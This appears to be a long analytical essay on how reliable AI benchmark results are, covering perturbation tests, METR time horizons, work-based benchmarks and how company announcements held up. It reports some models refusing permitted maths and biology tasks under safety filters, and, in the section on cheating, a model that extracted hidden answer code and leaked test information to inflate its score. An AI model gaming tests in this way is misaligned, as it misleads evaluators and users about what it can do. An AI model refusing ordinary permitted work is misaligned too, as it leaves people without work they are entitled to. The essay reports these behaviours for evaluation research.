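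*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) soon used the paper as a case study in why evaluations need proper statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a sign of fragility in the gap between a model's best and worst scores across 50 sets of 100 questions. The gap was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model has an 85% chance of getting any question right, a rough calculation shows that luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 16 points. The expected gap is somewhat smaller when some questions are much harder than others, but gaps of 12 to 15 points aren't surprising.

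The tally of 21 models out of 25 is harder to attribute to luck. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so these aren't 25 independent results.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed, and only four of the eight changes remained significant after allowing for this. When Długosz and colleagues asked the models to write a short program instead of doing the sums themselves, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. They found that copying learnt patterns was the best remaining explanation for only two models.

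These results show that the evidence was too weak for a general claim about language models, but not that the other 12 models were robust, because a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the most dramatic result.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its altered questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses. With all 945 usable clauses, scores fell by almost the same amount as in Apple's test, where GPT-4o had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 to remove every clause that a reasonable solver might take into account, such as one in which officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the remaining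 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

Progress in AI can't explain this result for GPT-4o, because the researchers used the version that was current when Apple published its paper. Ambiguous questions probably caused much of the original drop. But the filter may have been too generous to the models. GPT-5.5 threw out 88% of the clauses, and may have removed the ones that confuse AI models along with the ones that are truly ambiguous. This worry is less serious because the drops were still indistinguishable from zero when another AI judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. Testing people on the same questions would settle whether the clauses are misleading.

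### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another Apple team published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

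The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The Apple team concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down completely beyond a certain complexity.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that writing out every move for the largest towers would exceed the models' output limit of about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, a tower of 15 discs needs more than 300,000. When he asked models for a program that prints the moves instead, they could write one. He also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs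 of travellers and a boat that holds three people have no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures.

Lawsen later said that he had started the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about the impossible puzzles is still correct. The output limit explains less, because the 255 moves needed for a tower of eight discs fit easily within it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found that models solved very large river crossings once the puzzles were solvable, but still had trouble with towers of about eight discs.

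A small, constant error rate can look like a sudden breakdown when the score requires every move to be right, so even that failure needn't mean that reasoning collapses at a threshold. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five discs, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten.

### Changes of wording and format

By 2026, most superficial changes to a question had little effect on leading models' scores. *TEMPER* (2026) tested models on maths problems rewritten in emotional language. Thirteen of 14 mostly open-weight models did significantly worse on GSM8K. Scores for GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 changed by only 1 to 3%, too little to be statistically significant with 200 to 400 questions, though all four fell.

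In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much more drastic changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Their 13 alterations include reversing the order of the words, swapping terms for their opposites, alternating the letters of two problems, and writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The mathematics and the answers stayed the same. They told the model exactly how they had changed the text, except where they only added double negatives.

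GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the alterations and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. They handled substituted words fairly well but failed when the alteration broke words into separate letters, probably because language models read text in tokens, not letters, so scattered letters look very different from the text in their training data. Even Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid but only 65% when it snaked down the columns.

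Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model. Refusals are a problem for someone who needs an answer, but they aren't evidence that the model can't do the mathematics. A table that listed only the average loss would make Claude look about as fragile as the weakest open-weight model, even though their losses had different causes.

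The open-weight models' scores also fell for more than one reason. Golikov and colleagues cut off replies at 32,000 tokens and counted the cut-off replies as failures. On one alteration, a small Nemotron model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and got nothing right, so some of its attempts may have hit the limit. The test also measures more than robustness in the usual sense, because unscrambling a problem is a task in itself. People could do it with pen and paper, but Golikov and colleagues didn't measure how often they would make mistakes.

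The two competitions also contain only about 60 problems, which limits what their scores can show. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual method of calculating error bars greatly understates uncertainty for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Chance could easily explain GPT-5.4's 3% loss, but not losses of around 50%.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, give examples of stronger models failing more often after milder changes. They altered olympiad-level math problems by rephrasing them, renaming variables, or adding typos or distracting facts. On one geometry problem, GPT-5.2's score fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 60% to 30% because of typos.

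These are selected results on single problems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. With so few attempts, a fall from six successes to three could well be luck. Still, someone who searches for a damaging rewording can probably find one, just as a trained adversary found positions that defeat a superhuman Go program.

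Štefánik and colleagues set up a competition to test whether researchers can predict these failures by examining a model's inner workings. Entrants see a problem that a model solved and predict whether the model will still solve it after the alterations. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials, a simple method based on the model's internal signs of confidence was right 69% of the time, which is better than guessing but not yet accurate enough to certify a model as robust.

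### New evidence, conflicting instructions and impossible questions

Models have more trouble when the change affects what they should believe or do. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games in which a model asks questions to discover something hidden, such as a number or the structure of a network. They then restated the games in everyday terms, so that points in a network might become patients in an outbreak. They also tried adding irrelevant text, and giving a false answer to the model's second question and correcting it on the next turn. The table shows how many percentage points each change cost, with the everyday versions averaged over five levels of difficulty:

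| Model | Success on original games | Everyday terms | Irrelevant text | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 0.4 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 2.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 5.1 | 3.9 | 16.7 |

Everyday terms never lowered any model's score by more than 8.1 points at any level of difficulty, and they sometimes raised it slightly. A single corrected answer lowered all four models' scores more, even though the correction came immediately. Gemini lost the most points, partly because it started with the highest score.

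The models were also poor at identifying which evidence they needed. When Fan and colleagues gave them all the available evidence and asked which parts were unnecessary, GPT-5.4 discarded 76% of it, and its success rate then fell from 54.8% to 37.9%. A model that can reach the right answer may therefore be unable to identify what the answer depends on, which matters to anyone who relies on its explanations.

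Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found a similar pattern in a study of graded severity. Starting from the same 100 problems as *GSM-Symbolic*, Golsefid generated 4,473 altered questions with up to five levels of severity for each type of change. The models were small or already old: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini. The scores below are percentages, and heavily altered questions count for more:

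| Type of question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Reworded | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions added | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Rewording had little effect on any of the four models, and irrelevant sentences badly affected only GPT-4o mini. All four did worse when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint to use the wrong operation to a line presented as coming from an administrator. It isn't always clear what a model should do when the user's message contains both a problem and an order to ignore it. As with the ambiguous clauses, some of the failures may be reasonable readings of a confusing request.

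Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable. All four models usually flagged missing essential information. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o mini flagged the problem only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, flagged it 47% of the time, so more capable models aren't necessarily better at this. People make similar mistakes. In a French study from around 1980, most of the primary school pupils calculated a captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats on his ship.

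There is less evidence from outside mathematics. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams with "None of the other answers". Six models lost between about 9 and 38 percentage points on the 68 questions that remained valid after the change. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, lost the least. The result suggests that some models had been recognising the usual answer instead of working through the case. But the altered questions are harder for people too, who would have to rule out every other option, so not all of the drop can be counted as fragility. The models date from early 2025 or before.

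### Faults in the original tests

A drop in score after the questions are changed is meaningful only if the original score was accurate. Contamination can make that score too high, and wrong answer keys can make it too low. If the key to a 100-question benchmark is wrong for ten questions, a system that solved every question correctly would score 90%, while one that had memorised the key would score 100%.

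Both faults affected SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real bugs in public software and tests each fix. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct fixes. These are about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

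Together, these faults can reward memory over skill. For example, a test might require a specific function name that the problem never mentions. A good programmer would probably fail, while a model that had seen the published fix could pass. The audit provides little evidence about the problems that models usually solved, because OpenAI chose the ones they failed.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts and published by Epoch AI, contained many errors. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Errors weren't the main reason for low scores at first. The best score on the hardest tier at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, whereas a perfect system would have scored 58% even if 42% of the problems had been impossible to get right. Errors matter much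 more once systems are strong. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September 2026, which would be hard to interpret if many of the official answers were still wrong.

Perturbation tests need the same scrutiny as the benchmarks they check. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, recommend that evaluators examine errors individually and justify any claim about an ability that they base on a score. Examining errors revealed Claude's refusals and the impossible river crossings. The weak point of *GSM-Symbolic* was its step from scores to a claim about reasoning, because a model that subtracts the small apples may be able to reason but have misinterpreted the question.

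### Which kinds of fragility have shrunk?

Changing the names or wording in short maths problems, or adding irrelevant facts, no longer changes leading models' scores by more than a few points. Part of this apparent improvement comes from better tests, as GPT-4o's results show. Small open-weight models are still much more sensitive to format, so a company that switches to one to save money shouldn't assume it is as robust as a leading model with a similar benchmark score.

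Models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still have difficulty revising a conclusion after a correction. The evidence on conflicting instructions and impossible premises comes from weaker models, and newer ones may do better. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so we don't yet know whether its high scores would hold up if the questions were altered. Most of the studies altered maths problems or games with one right answer. Real work involves corrections and contradictory requests much more often than scrambled text, so the weaknesses that have shrunk the least may matter most there.

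## How reliable are the systems in real work?

A system that succeeds in 90% of its attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9 to the eighth power). The same calculation applies to the steps of a single long task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake.

The second figure assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. An agent that runs its own code or rereads its notes can catch some of its mistakes. If it repaired nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 would stay wrong, and its chance of getting all 100 steps right would rise to 90%. Mistakes are easiest to repair when the task gives feedback, such as a failing software test. Repair may come too late if the agent has already refunded the wrong customer. Errors can also lead to more errors, for example when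 an agent misreads a contract at the start and bases all its later work on the misreading.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow company policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct result. The paper also proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent would succeed in all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The evaluators estimate it by running each task several times. GPT-4o succeeded on less than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 was below 25% in the retail part of the test.

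The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The metric is useful for a programmer who can test ten versions of a function and keep the one that works, but not for a customer who gets only one answer.

An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k, because failures may be concentrated in certain tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would average 50% and have a pass^8 of about 33%. A system with an even chance on every task would also average 50%, but its pass^8 would be only 0.4%.

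Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tested whether reliability has improved along with accuracy. They compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 airline tasks that contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

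The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions still affected many of them. Leading models rarely have this trouble with short maths problems. Agents may be more sensitive to wording because a different first step can change the steps that follow. Across repeated runs, they tended to take the same kinds of action but in a different order.

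Recent models are more predictable in that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they haven't become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. For example, if an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and always says it is 80% sure, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help its user find the 20% it got wrong.

Users may see fewer failures than in 2024 despite the flat trend, because the score leaves out accuracy by design. A model can even lose points for consistency by sometimes solving a task its predecessor always failed. The Princeton group also used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The results still show that buyers can't infer consistency from a higher accuracy score.

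### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI system starts to fail. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It isn't the time the agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

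The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On METR's type of curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. The two published figures imply a factor of about 1.5 for this model, which is enough to extend the curve:

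| Success rate | Task length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extended curve |

The last row is too uncertain to rely on. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the table shows why a horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that someone can give a system a morning's work and expect a correct result.

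The two estimates also show that simple compounding doesn't describe this model well. If it failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual figure is 27 minutes, so the model failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate would predict. Error correction could contribute to this, as could short tasks that are hard for reasons other than length.

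Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This may be true over several years but not for each new model. The Decoder pointed out that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

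### When the system cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a time horizon can depend on scoring. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions of its work with code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

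| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the system could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. For a user, cheating is a reliability problem even if the model can do the work, because software that passes its tests by a trick may fail when someone uses it.

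Even without cheating, the estimates for strong models are uncertain because these models solve most of the tasks. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons, and the fix lowered some of them by 20%. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its older set of tasks, but every 89 days on the set it introduced in January.

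Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a small change in success rates could greatly shift a horizon in the 2-to-30-minute range, such as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes.

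In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more basically that METR timed too few people, chose them in a biased way, and used tasks that are unrealistic because they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences between its tasks and real work. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

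METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

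### Tests built from paid work

Nilsson's employment test is whether machines can do people's jobs, and several benchmarks now approximate it with samples of paid work. OpenAI released one of these, GDPval, in September 2025. It includes tasks such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet, drawn from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare the AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Of the models first tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83%.

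The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, produced a very different result. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. The best agent in the initial results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failed submissions were incomplete or amateurish, and some files didn't open. That result is too old to show what the systems of late 2026 can do, but it came only a month after GDPval's 47.6%, so progress can't explain the difference.

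Part of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, which language models are good at, while many freelance projects require design, sound or video. The standard also differs. In GDPval, a system gets credit for equalling one expert's work, and a narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one. Experts' verdicts on a subset of the tasks also matched only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

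The research firm SemiAnalysis also criticises GDPval for putting every necessary detail in the prompt, since finding the relevant information is a large part of most jobs. On 2 November 2026 it released GDPx, a test with assignments of up to eight hours in eleven fields. In one assignment, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that the best model scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in fields such as biology by making them refuse tasks.

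OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, for example by editing a spreadsheet and saving it in the right folder. A program checks the final state of the machine. In 2024 the best model completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for people. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. A newer test, OSWorld 2.0, has a strict score, which counts only tasks the agent completes in full, and a partial score, which gives credit for the parts it gets right.

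Partial and strict scores can differ widely for the same work. Suppose each task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial score would be 95%, but its strict score would be only about 60%. The partial score is a better guide to progress between models, while the strict score is more useful to someone who plans to use the result without checking it.

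### Results from inside companies

AI companies have begun to publish records of how their own staff use agents, which provide evidence from real tasks rather than invented ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an internal study from November 2026, estimates how often agents finished research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

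These estimates come from a company that sells agents, and researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that suit the agents. Still, a rate that doubles in seven months is evidence of progress outside benchmarks.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to estimate 80% time horizons for real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison needs adjusting because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark horizons three to four times too long.

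METR has also compared the cost of agents and people on a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors did roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR estimated that agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

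Unreliable agents can still speed up a whole company if people supervise them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, some staff estimated that they were working up to 12 times as fast.

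### Unreliable systems, missing context or slow review?

Missing context explains some failures. An agent can't know that a client hates pie charts unless someone tells it, and an employee who has worked with that client for years may never think to write it down. But Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools, and still got only 16 minutes. In GDPx's finance task, the files contained the facts and the models had to find them. Access to information is therefore not enough if a system can't work out what is relevant.

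Slow human review can also limit how much a company gains from agents, which can write code much faster than people can read it. Whether delegating a task saves time depends on how long review takes and how often the agent fails. Suppose a task would take an employee four hours, an agent gets it right 46% of the time, and the employee has to redo every failure from scratch. If checking takes one hour, delegating the task takes her 3.2 hours on average (1 + 0.54 × 4). If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 4.2 hours, so doing the task herself would be faster.

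With a success rate of 90%, the same task would take her 1.4 or 2.4 hours, most of it spent checking. Review therefore becomes the main bottleneck as systems improve, but it is necessary because they are unreliable. She could save much more time if the agent reliably flagged which results to check, but Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had barely improved on GAIA.

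## How have first announcements fared under later checks?

Companies usually announce AI results before anyone outside has checked them. Later checks have weakened some of these claims, left others unsettled and confirmed a few that experts had doubted. The cases below were chosen for prominence and variety, so they can't show what share of announcements hold up. Checkers also tend to pick claims that look important or suspicious, and they rarely publish confirmations of minor ones. OpenAI's robot hand and the ARC-AGI scores of o3 and Astra also belong among these cases, because each result was real but hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI had obtained it.

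### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulation of the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its score of 298 out of 400 was enough to pass in every state that uses this version of the exam.

Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, checked the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The percentile appeared to come from the February sitting in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

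| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | Not estimated |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, and only the human baseline changes. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, but he found that the essay graders hadn't followed the exam board's guidelines, so the essay score remains doubtful. GPT-4 probably did pass, but the claim that it beat nine in ten would-be lawyers is true only when it is compared with an unusually weak group.

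### "Sparks" that outsiders couldn't test

Later that month, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They had given an early version of GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, coding, law and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI. In a well-known example, the model wrote code that drew a recognisable unicorn, although Microsoft had tested it only with text.

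Outside researchers couldn't repeat the work because Microsoft had tested a version from before OpenAI's safety training, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, so outsiders couldn't tell which tasks were new to the model. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the paper was an example of companies using the format of research for publicity. Bubeck and colleagues had called their own approach subjective and informal.

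Later tests of the public version of GPT-4 confirmed its breadth but also found large gaps. For example, it scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. Later results like these can't confirm or refute the claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, because Bubeck and colleagues never said what result would have counted against it.

### o3 on FrontierMath

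On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. No earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI had run the test itself on a version of o3 it hadn't yet released. It had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only around the time of the announcement. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions.

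Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. It said OpenAI might have scored higher because it used a stronger harness or more computing power, or because the set of problems had grown from 180 to 290. The ARC Prize Foundation added that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. Both figures could be correct, but the lower one is for the model that customers received.

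Eight months after the o3 announcement, the public model GPT-5 reached the announced level, scoring about 25% in Epoch's evaluation. Both o3 scores are also more uncertain because they come from a version of FrontierMath with errors that Epoch corrected in 2026.

### From under 5% to a gold medal in four months

Sceptical findings can become outdated just as quickly. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested leading models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad problems within hours of their release, so they couldn't have been in the training data. Former olympiad contestants graded the full proofs. In the first version of *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), every model averaged less than 5%, though the models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored about 25%.

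In July, OpenAI and Google each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The competition's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its own. OpenAI published its proofs for mathematicians to read.

The group behind the March test also ran public models on the July problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored highest, with 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze. So in the same month that AI won gold, no model on sale could win bronze. The March result was accurate for the systems it covered, but it was a poor predictor of what language models could do by the summer.

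### Erdős problems, found and solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whose website lists the more than a thousand problems Erdős left, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

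Finding a forgotten proof under different terminology is useful, and nobody disputed that GPT-5 had done this. But Weil had announced the search result as a proof by GPT-5.

Weil's claim was false when he made it in October, but three months later AI systems did solve an open problem. GPT-5.2 produced an argument for problem 728, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after people had given feedback on a first attempt. As far as he and others could tell, the result wasn't in the literature, though similar results were. He also warned that AI tools succeeded on only one or two percent of the open problems, mostly easier ones.

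### Discoveries announced in 2026

Several of the next claims came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 19 July 2026 he posted a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. He had used Claude Fable 5 on the problem, which another mathematician had suggested. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A disproof can be much easier to check than a proof because a single counterexample is enough.

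On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a Lean proof that anyone could rerun, and that OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten at about $2,000. That is about $200 a result, but a customer with a particular problem would also have to pay if the model failed to solve it.

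The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme announcement was about credit. Reuters reported on 23 September that, according to the company, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A laboratory in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. "Helped discover" may still be accurate, but interpreting four years of someone else's results is very different from starting with none. Readers can't tell which Claude did without a record of what the laboratory supplied.

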